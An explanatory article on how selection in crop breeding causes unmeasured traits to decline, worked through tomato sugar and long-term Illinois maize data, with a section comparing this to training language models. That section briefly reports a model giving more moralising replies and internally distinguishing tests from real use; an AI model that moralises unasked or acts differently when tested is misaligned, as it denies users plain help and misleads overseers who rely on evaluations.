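# Unintended Trait Losses in Crop Breeding and What They Suggest About Training AI Models

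## How selection changes plants, and how training changes models

Breeders have given many modern tomato cultivars (named plant varieties that breeders produce and maintain) a mutation that turns the unripe fruit an even light green, which helps growers harvest evenly ripened fruit. In *Uniform ripening Encodes a Golden 2-like Transcription Factor*, Powell and colleagues (2012) traced the mutation to a gene that also influences photosynthesis in the developing fruit. They concluded that breeders selecting for colour had probably made ripe tomatoes worse by unintentionally reducing their sugar.

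Tomatoes are one case among many. *Reactivation of a loss-of-function SlGLK2 allele by frame-restoring genome editing in tomato* (Ezura and Park, 2026) lists disease resistance, salt and drought tolerance, root architecture and the nutritional value of fruit among the traits that people overlooked while selecting for what they could see or needed in the field. This pattern has some relevance to AI, because developers also adjust models repeatedly to improve a limited set of scores. How far the resemblance goes depends on how selection and training each work.

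### Domestication and crop improvement

Domestication is the early change of a wild plant into a crop, over centuries or millennia of cultivation. According to *Evolution of crop phenotypic spaces through domestication* (Wojcik, Belcram and colleagues, 2026), the earliest known cases date from about 12,000 years ago in the Fertile Crescent, and people have since cultivated or domesticated more than 2,500 plant species. For most of that time, farmers kept seed from the plants that had done best and sowed it the next season, without making deliberate crosses, as Voss-Fels, Stahl and Hickey (2019) explain in *Modern crop breeding for future food security*.

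Their example is seed shattering. A wild grass has to drop its ripe seed to spread. Farmers could carry home only the grain still on the stalk, so the seed they sowed the next year came disproportionately from rare mutants that held on to theirs. Wojcik and colleagues note that the debate about early farmers' intentions continues. *Crop plants as models for understanding plant adaptation and diversification* (Olsen and Wendel, 2013) counts the loss of shattering among the changes that people probably selected consciously, and the loss of seed dormancy among those that more likely came about unconsciously, as a by-product of sowing and harvesting.

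Crop improvement is the later, deliberate breeding of a crop that is already domesticated. Flint-Garcia, Feldmann and colleagues (2023) point out in *Diamonds in the not-so-rough* that domestication took hundreds or thousands of generations in an annual crop such as maize, while improvement has usually taken only tens. Long-lived crops do not fit this pattern well, since only a handful of generations separates modern citrus and strawberry cultivars from their wild progenitors. Olsen and Wendel roughly distinguish the results of the two processes by attributing traits that separate a crop from its wild relatives to domestication, and traits that still vary among cultivars usually to improvement. Some traits, such as fruit size, fit both categories.

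A breeder trying to recover a lost trait may still find it in an older traditional variety if it disappeared during improvement. If it disappeared during domestication, the breeder may have to use a crop wild relative, which is a living wild plant that is the crop's ancestor or closely related to it.

### The breeding cycle

Selection only works when plants differ, so a modern breeding programme starts by crossing two parents with complementary strengths to produce varied offspring. Wheat flowers normally pollinate themselves, so wheat breeders remove the anthers from one plant by hand and apply pollen from the other. Voss-Fels and colleagues write that programmes make anywhere from under a hundred to a few thousand such crosses, depending on their size. The rice programme at Louisiana State University develops about 300 new populations a year, according to *110 years of rice breeding at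 LSU*.

The offspring of a cross differ from one another and do not breed true at first. *Improving global food security through accelerated plant breeding* explains that rice or wheat lines need six to eight generations of self-pollination before they are uniform enough for advanced trials, which is one of the main reasons breeding is slow. Once a line is uniform, the breeder can grow it in many places and over several years. These repeated trials are necessary because yield depends on soil, weather and farming practice as well as on genes. Voss-Fels and colleagues give the example of two maize varieties, one with shallow roots and one with deep roots. On sandy soil with frequent rain, the shallow-rooted variety may yield more because it uses few resources to grow roots. In a drought on deep soil, the deep-rooted variety yields more.

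Breeders select for different traits at different stages. The Louisiana programme selects first on plant height, maturity and plant type. These traits have high heritability, which means that offspring inherit a large share of the variation in them in a way selection can use. Grain yield and milling characteristics, which have lower heritability, come later. The best lines then serve as parents for the next round of crosses, and a few go forward as possible cultivars. The breeder typically submits only one or two to an official testing authority, which runs its own trials, often for two years, before farmers can buy the seed. The process can take one to two decades from first cross to registration.

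*Plant Variety Protection* describes a typical commercial maize breeder in the United States, who screens about 1,000 plants to find 10 to 15 parents and raises more than 150,000 progeny from them. The breeder evaluates the progeny for six or seven years and eliminates over 99.9 per cent. On those figures, about 150 plants survive.

Breeders decide which plants to keep using a short list of measurements. In a trial, they record a rice plant's height, maturity date and yield. Its grain also contains some amount of zinc, and its leaves are more or less palatable to caterpillars, but if nobody records these traits, they cannot count for or against the plant. They are still kept or lost along with the measured traits, because a breeder can only keep or discard whole plants. Most of what follows depends on this distinction between traits that are measured and traits that are merely present.

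A trait that isn't being selected for may also change by chance. If a population descends from only 10 or 15 parents, it will lack any allele (one of the alternative versions of a gene) that none of them carried. Flint-Garcia and colleagues attribute much of the genetic diversity lost in the first stages of domestication to this kind of sampling, and add that modern breeding accentuates it. But chance doesn't favor one direction of change over another, so a trait will change the same way repeatedly only if something links it to the trait under selection or to field conditions.

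### How selecting one trait changes another

Five routes account for most of the cases:

- Pleiotropy: one gene affects two or more traits, so a new version of the gene changes them together.
- Linkage drag: unwanted alleles come along with a selected one because they lie near it on the chromosome.
- Competition for limited resources: what the plant puts into one organ or substance it cannot put into another. A related case is the dilution effect, in which yield grows faster than the amount of a nutrient, so that the nutrient's concentration falls.
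- Relaxed selection: the pressure that kept a trait in place comes to an end, after which the trait may decay.
- Deliberate removal: breeders get rid of a trait for a good reason, and it turns out to have had a second use.

Pleiotropy and linkage drag look alike from the outside because in both, selecting for one trait brings another with it. In linkage drag, the traits come from neighbouring genes, which the reshuffling of chromosomes in each generation will eventually separate. Reshuffling can't separate the traits in pleiotropy because the same gene causes both.

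Genes near a selected allele can stay with it for a long time. Suppose a breeder wants one disease-resistance allele from a wild relative. After the first cross, the breeder repeatedly mates the offspring with the cultivar, a procedure called backcrossing, and each round halves the remaining wild genome on average. Five halvings leave 1/32, about 3 per cent, which is the figure Flint-Garcia and colleagues give. More of the wild genome survives around the wanted allele, because the breeder keeps only plants that carry that allele at every round, and the neighbouring genes stay with it. The surviving stretch can hold dozens to hundreds of genes. In sunflower, such stretches lowered yield, and did more harm when they came from more distantly related species.

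In rice, an allele for resistance to blast, a fungal disease, sat close to a gene that spoiled the quality of the grain, and an allele for drought tolerance sat close to a gene that made the plants too tall. *Harvesting the Promising Fruits of Genomics* describes how researchers had to sequence the region in a large population to find a plant in which the link had broken. The problem can arise with alleles already in the crop as well as those brought in from wild plants, because strong selection on any allele can carry its neighbours along. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Genetic Mutational Load Throughout Tomato Domestication History* describes how harmful mutations can build up this way in and around the regions under selection.

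Competition for resources within a plant can cause trait losses however its genes are arranged. The short-stemmed wheats that spread from the 1960s put a larger share of their total mass into grain, and so a smaller share into everything else. Breeders wanted this shift and measured it. The same trade-off causes a loss when "everything else" includes something useful that nobody measures.

Relaxed selection happens when farming removes pressures that plants faced in the wild. Wojcik and colleagues describe the cultivated field as having less competition and predation than the wild habitat. A mutation that weakens a plant's defences would be a serious disadvantage in the wild, but it may do the plant no harm in a sprayed and weeded field. It can therefore spread even if the farmer never selects against the defence.

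In other cases, people remove a trait deliberately. Many wild plants contain toxic or bitter compounds, and Olsen and Wendel list their reduction among the common results of domestication. People who eat the crop have good reason to want these compounds gone, but some of the compounds also kept insects off.

The routes overlap in practice, which makes it hard to tell which one caused a particular loss. Suppose a crop has less of some defensive compound than its wild ancestor. Farmers may have bred it out because it tasted bad, it may have declined because plants in the field did just as well without it, or the plant may have had fewer resources to make it once the fruit grew larger. Comparing the crop with its ancestor shows that the compound declined, but not why. Distinguishing among the three explanations requires crosses, gene edits or controlled trials.

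The genetic correlation measures how closely the inherited parts of two traits vary together. It runs from -1 to 1 and helps to predict how far an unselected trait will move when another is selected (its "correlated response"). Wojcik and colleagues measured between 11 and 57 traits in each of 13 crops and their wild progenitors, and found that the observed correlations between traits weakened progressively with time since domestication.

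In what follows, a silent change is a real change that no one doing the selecting was measuring. Such a change can still be large or easy to detect. Tomato breeders, for example, could have measured sugar with an instrument at any time. Silent also differs from unintended, because a breeder may knowingly accept a side effect. One act of selection can be silent in one respect and not in another. Someone who breeds out a bitter compound knows that the taste has changed, but may not know that insects now find the plant easier to eat. In legumes, *Unraveling Origin, History, Genetics, and Strategies for Accelerated Domestication and Diversification* lists reduced toxins among the usual marks of domestication, and suggests that shifts in mineral content and losses of carotenoids (pigments the body can convert to vitamin A) may have been accidents.

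### How developers train a model

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the adjustable numbers that set how strongly one part of the model affects another. A model commonly has billions of weights, and they are random before training begins.

The first stage is pretraining. Developers run an immense quantity of text through the model and correct the weights after each batch by gradient descent, the procedure that trains a model by repeatedly adjusting its weights in the direction that lowers its measured error. The error, L, is large when the model gave a low probability to the word that in fact came next. If the text reads "the capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.2, the usual measure of error is -ln 0.2, or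 about 1.6. At a probability of 0.8 it would be about 0.2. The training software works out, for every weight, how steeply L would rise or fall if that weight moved slightly. This list of slopes is the gradient. All the weights then take a small step downhill:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient of L

The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. A full training run repeats this step many times. The model learns grammar, geography and arithmetic to the extent that doing so lowers the error, without anyone programming them in.

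The resulting base model has learned a lot but is awkward to use. It treats an instruction as text to continue (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026), and may well respond to a question with more questions. Developers therefore fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples or rewards. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples are instructions paired with good responses, and the model learns to produce responses of that form.

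Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores instead of example answers. In the version that uses human ratings, people compare pairs of responses and say which they prefer. Developers train a second network, the reward model, on thousands of these comparisons until it can predict the preference. The language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. Direct preference optimization, which needs less computation, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that developers frequently skip preference training for these tasks and reward correct results instead. It also stresses that none of these methods can reinforce an attempt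 that the model never makes.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers typically alternate between further training and testing before release, until the results meet their specification. The tests therefore help determine which version of a model developers keep. These tests cover many areas. The developer Anthropic's July 2026 report on its model Claude Opus 5, for example, covers software engineering, mathematics, long documents, computer use and healthcare, among other things. Outsiders also test models. The independent evaluator METR tested Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic reported in September that the findings agreed with its own assessment.

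Such testing does catch side effects. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 produced markedly fewer invented facts and less flattery than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more replies that were too discouraging or moralising. Anthropic had a measure for discouraging replies, so it detected this change. It also found that the model's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, though with only modest effects on behaviour so far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of a more general "evaluation gap", in which results before release often seem to overstate how useful a system will be in practice because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real tasks.

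*Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that combine a model with a "harness", ordinary computer code that assembles the model's instructions, calls other programs and keeps track of the task. A new harness can change what a user sees without changing the model's weights. The comparison with breeding concerns changes to the weights. When developers adjust them to improve one behaviour that they measure, do other behaviours that nobody is measuring also change? If so, does this happen by any of the routes known from crops, or by a route that plants do not have?

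## Predicting how far an unselected trait will move

Charles Darwin noticed that selecting one feature of an animal tends to change others. In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), he observed that pigeons with short beaks have small feet and those with long beaks have large ones. He wrote that a breeder who keeps selecting some peculiarity will "almost certainly unconsciously modify other parts of the structure", and he attributed this to "mysterious laws" that he called the correlation of growth. He changed "unconsciously" to "unintentionally" in the 1861 edition, according to Darwin Online.

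Darwin could not say how large such a change would be. Quantitative genetics, the study of inherited traits that vary by degree, later supplied formulas for estimating it.

### The breeder's equation

The simplest formula covers a single trait:

R = h²S

S, the selection differential, is the difference in average between the plants chosen as parents and the whole population they came from. R, the response, is the change in the population's average one generation later. The heritability, h², is the share of the parents' advantage that reappears in their offspring, from 0 to 1.

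Smith (1908), in *Ten Generations of Corn Breeding*, describes a maize experiment that began at the University of Illinois in 1896. The grain of the original crop averaged 10.92 per cent protein. The ears chosen to start a low-protein strain averaged 8.96 per cent, so S was -1.96 percentage points. The crop grown from them averaged 10.55 per cent, so R was -0.37. Dividing R by S gives a heritability of about 0.19. Geneticists call this the realized heritability because it is calculated from the observed response. One season gives only a rough value because weather also affects protein. In the drought of 1901 the kernels did not fill properly with starch, and the percentage of protein jumped even in the low-protein strain.

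Breeders often know what fraction of plants they will keep before they know S. They can then write S as iσ, where σ is the trait's standard deviation (a measure of how widely the plants differ) and i is the selection intensity, which is the selection differential measured in standard deviations. The equation becomes R = i · h² · σ. For a trait with a bell-shaped distribution, i depends only on the fraction kept, and is 1.4 for the top fifth and about 1.755 for the top tenth.

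### Adding a second trait

Suppose a breeder selects on trait X and ignores trait Y. The expected change in Y per generation is its correlated response:

CR = i · h_X · h_Y · r_A · σ_Y

- i is the intensity of selection on X.
- h_X and h_Y are the square roots of the two heritabilities.
- r_A is the genetic correlation between X and Y. The A stands for "additive", the part of the genes' effects that parents pass on predictably.
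- σ_Y is the phenotypic standard deviation of Y, which measures how widely plants differ in Y for any reason, genetic or environmental.

The formula follows from the breeder's equation. A plant's breeding value for a trait is the summed effect of the alleles it can pass on, and the standard deviation of breeding values is h times the phenotypic standard deviation. Selection on X therefore raises the average breeding value for X by i · h_X standard deviations of those breeding values. The average breeding value for Y shifts in proportion to r_A, by i · h_X · r_A of its own standard deviations. Multiplying by the size of that standard deviation, h_Y · σ_Y, converts the shift into the units in which the breeder measures Y.

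In this example, a breeder keeps the top 10 per cent of plants for X. The heritabilities are 0.5 for X and 0.4 for Y, with square roots of about 0.707 and 0.632, and the genetic correlation is -0.4.

Change in X = 1.755 × 0.5 = 0.88 standard deviations

Change in Y = 1.755 × 0.707 × 0.632 × (-0.4) = -0.31 standard deviations

A drop of 0.31 standard deviations would be easy to overlook in a single season, particularly if the weather affects Y too. But if nothing in the formula changed, ten generations would raise X by 8.8 standard deviations and lower Y by 3.1. Fewer than one plant in a thousand in the starting population would have had a Y as low as the new average.

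The formula uses the genetic correlation, which can differ from the correlation a breeder sees in the field. A dry year lowers starch and raises the percentage of protein, but the weather causes that association and the plants do not pass it on. Geneticists separate out the inherited part by comparing relatives or running selection experiments. Either method requires measuring both traits, so a breeder who has never measured Y cannot use the formula to find out that Y is falling.

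The numbers in the equation also change over ten generations. Selection makes favourable alleles more common, and once every plant carries the same allele of a gene, that gene no longer contributes to the variation. Breeding from few parents removes more alleles by chance. The genetic correlation can also shift, because it combines the effects of many genes. Some may raise both X and Y, while others raise X and lower Y. If the two groups are about equally strong, the correlation starts near zero, but it will move away from zero if selection uses up the variation in one group first.

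### Many traits at once

Breeding changes far more than two traits. The evolutionary biologist Russell Lande extended the breeder's equation to any number of them in 1979:

Δz = Gβ

Δz lists the change in each trait's average over one generation. β lists the strength of direct selection on each trait, after removing the effects of selection on the other measured traits. In 1983 Lande and Stevan Arnold showed how to estimate β from data on individuals. G is a square table of inherited variation. Its diagonal entries give each trait's additive genetic variance, the variation that selection can act on. The off-diagonal entries give the genetic covariances, which measure how much the inherited parts of two traits vary together.

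If we measure both traits from the example in standard deviations, the diagonal entries of G are the heritabilities, 0.5 and 0.4. The off-diagonal entry is r_A · h_X · h_Y, or -0.179. Direct selection is 1.755 on X and zero on Y.

Change in X = (0.5 × 1.755) + (-0.179 × 0) = 0.88

Change in Y = (-0.179 × 1.755) + (0.4 × 0) = -0.31

The results are the same as before, and the second line shows where the loss comes from. Nobody selects on Y, so its heritability contributes nothing, and the whole change comes from the off-diagonal entry. If every off-diagonal entry were zero, each trait would respond only to selection on itself.

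With more traits, these indirect effects add up or cancel. Selecting on five traits changes a sixth by the sum of five such products, and several weak covariances with effects in the same direction can change it as much as one strong covariance. Breeders can counteract an unwanted change by also selecting on the affected trait, provided they measure it. Estimating G is laborious, since ten traits require 10 variances and 45 covariances. Neural networks have a rough counterpart to G, which describes how training on one input changes the output for another.

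### The Illinois maize experiment

The Illinois experiment is useful for checking these formulas against real plants because it ran for over a century and its staff kept records of traits they were not selecting. *Phenotypic Response to Selection for Protein in Maize Kernels* (Heller, 2018) describes its origin as a practical test by the chemist Cyril Hopkins of whether breeding could alter the composition of the grain. Livestock feeders wanted more protein, starch manufacturers wanted less, mills wanted more oil, and pig farmers wanted less oil because oily maize made soft pork.

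Hopkins started with 163 ears of the variety Burr's White. The kernels on one ear are nearly alike in composition, so he could analyse a few rows and still plant the rest. He took the 24 ears highest in protein, the 12 lowest in protein, the 24 highest in oil and the 12 lowest in oil, and founded a separate strain from each group. In every later generation the breeders analysed ears from each strain and kept roughly the most extreme fifth. They also tested samples from the oil strains for protein and samples from the protein strains for oil.

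To rule out differences in soil, the station planted high-protein and low-protein seed side by side in the same hills. Smith reports that in 1899 the plant from high-protein seed had more protein in all but ten of 137 pairs.

After ten generations, protein was 14.26 per cent in the high-protein strain and 8.64 per cent in the low-protein strain. Oil, which started at 4.70 per cent, was 7.37 per cent in the high-oil strain and 2.66 per cent in the low-oil strain. Further selection moved the strains well outside the range of ordinary maize. Dudley (2007), in *From Means to QTL*, gives 22.4 per cent oil for the high-oil strain at generation 100. The high-protein strain had reached about 30 per cent protein by 2017, after 116 rounds of selection.

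The low strains reached a lower limit. Heller reports that oil in the low-oil strain fell below what the instruments could detect, and that both low strains germinated poorly. Heller's later data cast doubt on Dudley's 2007 statement that the high strains had not reached a limit. Protein in the high-protein strain shows no upward trend after 1978, and oil in the high-oil strain was no higher in 2010 than in 2000. Plants in the high-protein strain still varied as much as ever, though, so a lack of visible differences to select on does not explain why it stalled.

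The high strains could go so far because many genes affect each trait. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* cites evidence that at least 50 regions of the genome contributed to the difference in oil, none accounting for more than 2 per cent. Dudley estimates that the alleles for high oil and high protein were fairly uncommon in Burr's White. Few if any of its plants would have carried most of them, but selection could accumulate them over generations.

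### What happened to starch, kernels and yield

Starch fell steeply in both the high-oil and high-protein strains. In the high-oil strain, oil rose from 161 to 224 grams per kilogram of grain between generations 65 and 100, while starch fell from 435 to 336. In the high-protein strain, protein rose from 228 to 269 grams per kilogram between generations 67 and 99, while starch fell from 327 to 234.

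Some of this is arithmetic, because a kilogram of grain that contains more oil must contain less of something else. But the high-protein strain lost 93 grams of starch per kilogram and gained only 41 grams of protein, with no significant change in oil, so displacement by protein explains less than half of the starch loss.

Smith found that selection for high oil also produced kernels with proportionally larger germs. The germ, the part that grows into the new plant, holds about four-fifths of a kernel's oil. Ears in the high-oil strain were shorter, thinner and lighter than those in the low-oil strain, and the high-protein ears were somewhat smaller than the low-protein ones. A century later, Heller describes the seeds of the high-protein strain as tiny and compact, and reports that smaller seeds are associated with higher oil and protein across the experiment.

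The early evidence on yield is harder to interpret. Smith compared the strains with a standard variety from the sixth generation onwards and concluded that selection for high protein had reduced yield, while the other three strains had mostly kept theirs. However, the breeders had taken no special precautions against inbreeding, which lowers yield in maize whatever trait is being selected. Every plant in the high-protein strain descended through its mothers from one ear grown in 1901. The breeders had also begun to discard low-yielding rows, which would have hidden some of the yield lost by selecting for composition.

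Later crosses partly avoid this problem by comparing high-oil and low-oil plants within the same mixed family. *Verification of QTL for Grain Starch Content* summarises one such study, which crossed the high-oil strain with a standard maize line. Among the descendants, oil correlated at -0.75 with starch and -0.29 with kernel weight, and plants with more oil tended to yield less. Inbreeding alone therefore does not seem to explain the loss of starch and yield.

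That is less certain for other differences between the strains. Heller describes the high-protein plants as thick-stalked with dark green leaves, and the low-protein plants as taller, with narrow, yellowish leaves and tiny roots. Protein and leaf colour may well share a cause, since both depend on nitrogen. But Hopkins founded only one strain for each direction of selection, so chance could have produced some of the contrast. The breeders had no replicated strains until after generation 100, when they started two from the high-protein line and selected both for lower protein. Protein fell nearly twice as fast in one as in the other, although genetic tests suggest the faster one may have accidentally crossed with an older strain.

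### Lasting and temporary correlations

A genetic correlation that comes from linkage fades as chromosomes exchange segments, but one that comes from pleiotropy does not. If two genes separate in a fraction c of reproductive cells, the share of their association that survives t generations of random mating is (1 - c)^t. After ten generations, about 0.1 per cent of the association remains for genes on different chromosomes, where c is 0.5, compared with 35 per cent if c is 0.1 and 90 per cent if c is 0.01.

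Dudley, Dijkhuizen and colleagues (2004) used this to test the Illinois strains in *Effects of Random Mating on Marker–QTL Associations*. They crossed the high-protein and low-protein strains, let the descendants mate at random, and compared 200 families from the start with 200 from four generations later. The genetic variance for protein and starch fell, as expected if the high-protein alleles had been inherited together on the same chromosomes and random mating had then separated them. The effects of individual stretches of chromosome on the two traits also shrank by about half.

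If linkage had also caused the correlation between protein and starch, that correlation should have weakened too. Dudley collected the correlations from this cross and from a similar cross between the oil strains. These are based on the plants' measured composition, but he reports that the genetic correlations were similar.

| Cross | Rounds of random mating | Starch and protein | Starch and oil | Protein and oil |
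|---|---|---|---|---|
| High protein × low protein | 1 | -0.95 | -0.25 | 0.15 |
| High protein × low protein | 5 | -0.94 | -0.25 | 0.14 |
| High protein × low protein | 7 | -0.92 | -0.40 | 0.05 |
| High oil × low oil | 1 | -0.69 | -0.39 | 0.30 |
| High oil × low oil | 5 | -0.62 | -0.21 | 0.09 |
| High oil × low oil | 10 | -0.65 | -0.55 | 0.23 |

The correlation between starch and protein barely changed in either cross, so loose linkage cannot explain it. Pleiotropy is a more likely cause. It would arise if starch and protein competed for space and materials inside the kernel, because a gene that increased one would then tend to reduce the other. In the protein cross, 40 of the 50 chromosome regions that affected protein also affected starch. Very tight linkage remains possible, since a region can contain many genes and ten rounds of mating rarely separate genes that are very close together.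 *Mean and variance heterogeneity loci impact kernel compositional traits in maize*, a more recent study, found the same negative correlations and still names both explanations.

Protein and oil, by contrast, were only weakly correlated throughout. In the oil cross, the correlation fell from 0.30 to 0.09, and it was 0.23 in a later experiment with different families. Smith had found almost no correlation between them in the original 163 ears (0.04), yet within five years of selection the high-oil strain also had clearly more protein than the low-oil strain. Selection may have brought alleles for the two traits together, or the few ears that founded each strain may have combined them by chance.

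### How well predictions held over many generations

Leng's *Predicted and Actual Responses During Long-Term Selection for Chemical Composition in Maize* (1961) compares forecasts with 61 generations of the Illinois data. Earlier researchers had made 12 predictions by extending the trend lines, and at least nine were seriously wrong. For example, after generation 50 they expected the high-protein strain to stay at 19.5 per cent protein, but ten generations later it was at 22.8 per cent.

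Leng then applied the formula R = i · h² · σ to each decade of selection, using the realized heritability from the decade before. Of 24 predictions, 14 were too high, 5 were too low and 5 were reasonably accurate. At the rates predicted early on, the low-oil strain's oil would have reached zero within another 10 to 20 generations.

Dudley's figures show two reasons for the errors. First, the realized heritability of oil fell from 0.50 in the first nine generations to 0.08 in generations 59 to 88. Second, the breeders began to apply nitrogen fertiliser in generation 53, after which the high-protein strain's gain per generation nearly doubled, from 1.4 to 2.6 grams per kilogram. The fertiliser presumably allowed alleles for high protein to take effect, and nobody could have predicted the faster gain from earlier harvests.

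Leng tested only the traits under selection. Predicting a correlated response also requires the second trait's heritability and the genetic correlation, so more numbers can drift. The Illinois record suggests the sign of a strong correlation is dependable. Starch fell as protein rose for a century, and when breeders reversed the selection for high protein, starch rose again.

The weak correlation between oil and protein poorly predicted how selecting for one would change the other. If the correlation had stayed constant and positive, oil should have risen in the high-protein strain about as readily as it fell in the low-protein strain. Over 70 generations, oil fell from 47 to 31 grams per kilogram in the low-protein strain but did not change in the high-protein strain. Protein should also have fallen in the low-oil strain. Dudley reports that protein rose in both oil strains, from 109 to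 about 150 grams per kilogram, although he elsewhere gives 118 for the low-oil strain at generation 70. Fertiliser may have contributed to the rise, since it increases the protein content of maize grain.

Leng forecast oil content more accurately than the standard formula by projecting the size of the germ and the percentage of oil within it separately. Between generations 6 and 40, the high-oil strain had changed mainly in germ size, which rose from 14 to 21.5 per cent of the kernel. In the low-oil strain, the germ had hardly shrunk, but its oil content had halved. For the high-oil strain at generation 60, Leng's method predicted 14.9 per cent oil and the standard formula predicted 17.2, while the actual figure was 14.8. For the low-oil strain, his method predicted 0.65 per cent and the formula predicted 1.20, while the actual figure was 0.77. Leng could not do the same for protein because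 he had no satisfactory way to divide it into parts.

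## One gene with two effects: even ripening and sugar in tomatoes

A single mutation gave tomato growers evenly coloured fruit, whereas selection in the Illinois maize acted on many genes at once, each with little effect on its own. The mutation adds one letter to the tomato's DNA, and researchers have traced its effects through to the sugar in the ripe fruit. They still disagree about how much sugar the fruit lost when breeders adopted it.

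### What growers gained

Unripe tomatoes of the older type have "green shoulders", a dark green area around the stem. The shoulders stay green longer than the rest of the fruit, so growers find it harder to judge when to pick, and shoppers may think the fruit is unripe. A plant with two copies of the uniform-ripening mutation (*u*) bears fruit that is light green all over and reddens evenly.

Breeders came across the mutation in the late 1920s (Technology Networks, *Link discovered between tomato ripening color and taste*). The agricultural experiment station in Fargo, North Dakota, released a cultivar carrying it in 1930 (WFIT, *How The Taste Of Tomatoes Went Bad (And Kept On Going)*, 2012). *Vegetable Cultivar Descriptions for North America* (cucurbit.info, 2016) lists the cultivar as Allred, a cross between a uniform-colour line and the cultivar Bison, and probably the first commercial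 tomato with uniform colour.

Yeager, a North Dakota breeder, published the first description of the gene in 1935. He was passionate about breeding a tomato with more vitamins, one "as good as oranges", according to the State Historical Society of North Dakota's *North Dakota agricultural college experiment stations*. The mutation he described was later found to lower vitamin E.

Accounts differ on when the mutation became standard. Powell and colleagues wrote in 2012 that breeders had been selecting light green fruit for about 70 years (their paper is reprinted with annotations in Science in the Classroom's *It's not easy being green tomatoes*). In *Effect of Immature Green Tomato Fruit Color on Yellow Shoulder Incidence*, Mattia and Scott (2017) wrote that breeders had generally selected for it over the last four decades. By 2012, Ann Powell told WFIT, it was "a little hard to find" a modern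 production variety without the mutation. The mutation is recessive, so a single working copy of the gene brings the green shoulders back. Hybrid seed companies therefore need *u* in both parents, which may help explain why it became so common.

Breeders had a second reason to want uniform light green fruit. In a disorder called yellow shoulder, the top of the fruit stays hard and yellow, and packers throw the fruit away. Breeders had long observed that green-shouldered plants suffered more from it, but Mattia and Scott found no published data to confirm this, so they ran a field trial in Florida in 2013. In spring, an average of 24.2 per cent of the fruit on green-shouldered plants had the disorder, against 10.3 per cent on plants with uniform light green fruit. The autumn figures were 29.9 and 11.5 per cent, but that difference was not statistically significant. The benefit is limited to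 fruit that ripens in the sun, because tomatoes picked green and ripened in the dark with ethylene gas do not develop the disorder.

The spread of *u* was crop improvement, since breeders made the change in the twentieth century, and many heirloom tomatoes still carry the working gene. Some papers loosely describe it as domestication. Lupi, Lira and colleagues (2019) write in *Solanum lycopersicum GOLDEN 2-LIKE 2 transcription factor affects fruit quality* that selection fixed the mutation "during tomato domestication", and Ezura and Park often mention domestication and crop improvement together.

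### From one extra letter to less sugar

Powell was studying genetically engineered tomatoes for another purpose when she noticed that some had very dark green fruit but ordinary leaves. Her group searched for a natural tomato gene with the same effect and found one, which a team at Cornell University also found independently.

To locate the mutation, Powell and colleagues used crosses between light green cultivars and two wild relatives with dark shoulders, and looked for the stretch of DNA that was inherited together with fruit colour. This narrowed the search to about 60,500 letters on chromosome 10, containing eight predicted genes. One of these, *SlGLK2*, resembled genes that in other plants control the development of chloroplasts, the structures that use light to make sugar. *SlGLK2* had an extra A at the same point in all 11 light green tomatoes whose sequences the team compared. The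 seven dark-shouldered tomatoes and wild relatives lacked it, and no other difference in the gene separated the two groups.

Cells read a gene's letters in groups of three, each of which specifies one amino acid in a protein, so one extra letter shifts every group after it and can disable the gene. In *u*, the shifted sequence soon contains a stop signal, so the cell makes a protein of 80 amino acids instead of 310. Ezura and Park point out that the missing part includes the section that attaches to DNA. The protein cannot work without that section.

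The full-length protein is a transcription factor. It attaches to DNA and raises the activity of genes for making chlorophyll and capturing light. Without it, the green fruit develops fewer and poorer chloroplasts, so it makes less sugar. The fruit stores some of this sugar as starch and turns the starch back into sugar as it ripens, so the ripe fruit also ends up with less sugar.

The effect is limited because leaves supply most of a tomato's sugar. Powell and colleagues estimate that the fruit itself makes up to 20 per cent. Even light green fruit makes some. When the team grew it in the dark, its soluble solids (the dissolved material in the juice, mostly sugar) fell by a further 30 per cent.

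The leaves stay healthy because tomatoes have a second gene of the same type, *SlGLK1*. Both genes are active in leaves, but only *SlGLK2* is active in the fruit. It is about eight times as active near the stem as at the other end, so working copies darken the shoulders rather than the whole fruit. The healthy leaves also help explain how the loss could go unnoticed, since a mutation that damaged them would probably have reduced yield, which breeders measured.

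Adding a full-length copy of the gene made light green fruit dark, and suppressing it in four dark-shouldered lines made their fruit light green. These experiments also help to distinguish pleiotropy from linkage. Earlier research had found that a region near *u* affected soluble solids, so a variant close to the mutation, rather than the mutation itself, might have lowered sugar. But the researchers could raise sugar by adding a single gene of this type, without replacing the region around *u*, so one gene affects both colour and sugar.

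### Adding a gene and repairing one

Powell and colleagues measured the effect on sugar in engineered plants and in ordinary cultivars. The engineered plants were light green tomatoes with an added *GLK* gene from *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a small weed that plant geneticists often study. The added gene gave unripe fruit three to six times as much chlorophyll and about twice as many chloroplasts. Ripe fruit had 40 per cent more glucose and fructose, and 21 per cent more soluble solids. Lycopene, the red pigment, rose by 10 to 60 per cent. Fruit size and yield did not change.

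The ordinary cultivars were Ailsa Craig, which has green shoulders, and Craigella, a nearly identical tomato that carries *u*. Here the difference was much smaller. Ailsa Craig had 10 per cent more soluble solids than Craigella.

News reports concentrated on the 40 per cent figure. The Los Angeles Times' *Why supermarket tomatoes tend to taste bland* cites it, as does Yong (2012), *Why supermarket tomatoes look great but taste bland*, which attributes the loss of taste to a single genetic change. But the figure does not measure what breeders lost, because they disabled a gene that works mainly in the shoulders, whereas the engineered plants had an added gene active throughout the fruit. The engineered tomatoes were dark green all over and had more chloroplasts than the older cultivars would have had. The 40 per cent also covers only two sugars, so the 10 per cent should be compared with the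 21 per cent rise in soluble solids. US Department of Agriculture rules barred the team from eating the engineered fruit, so they could not check how it tasted.

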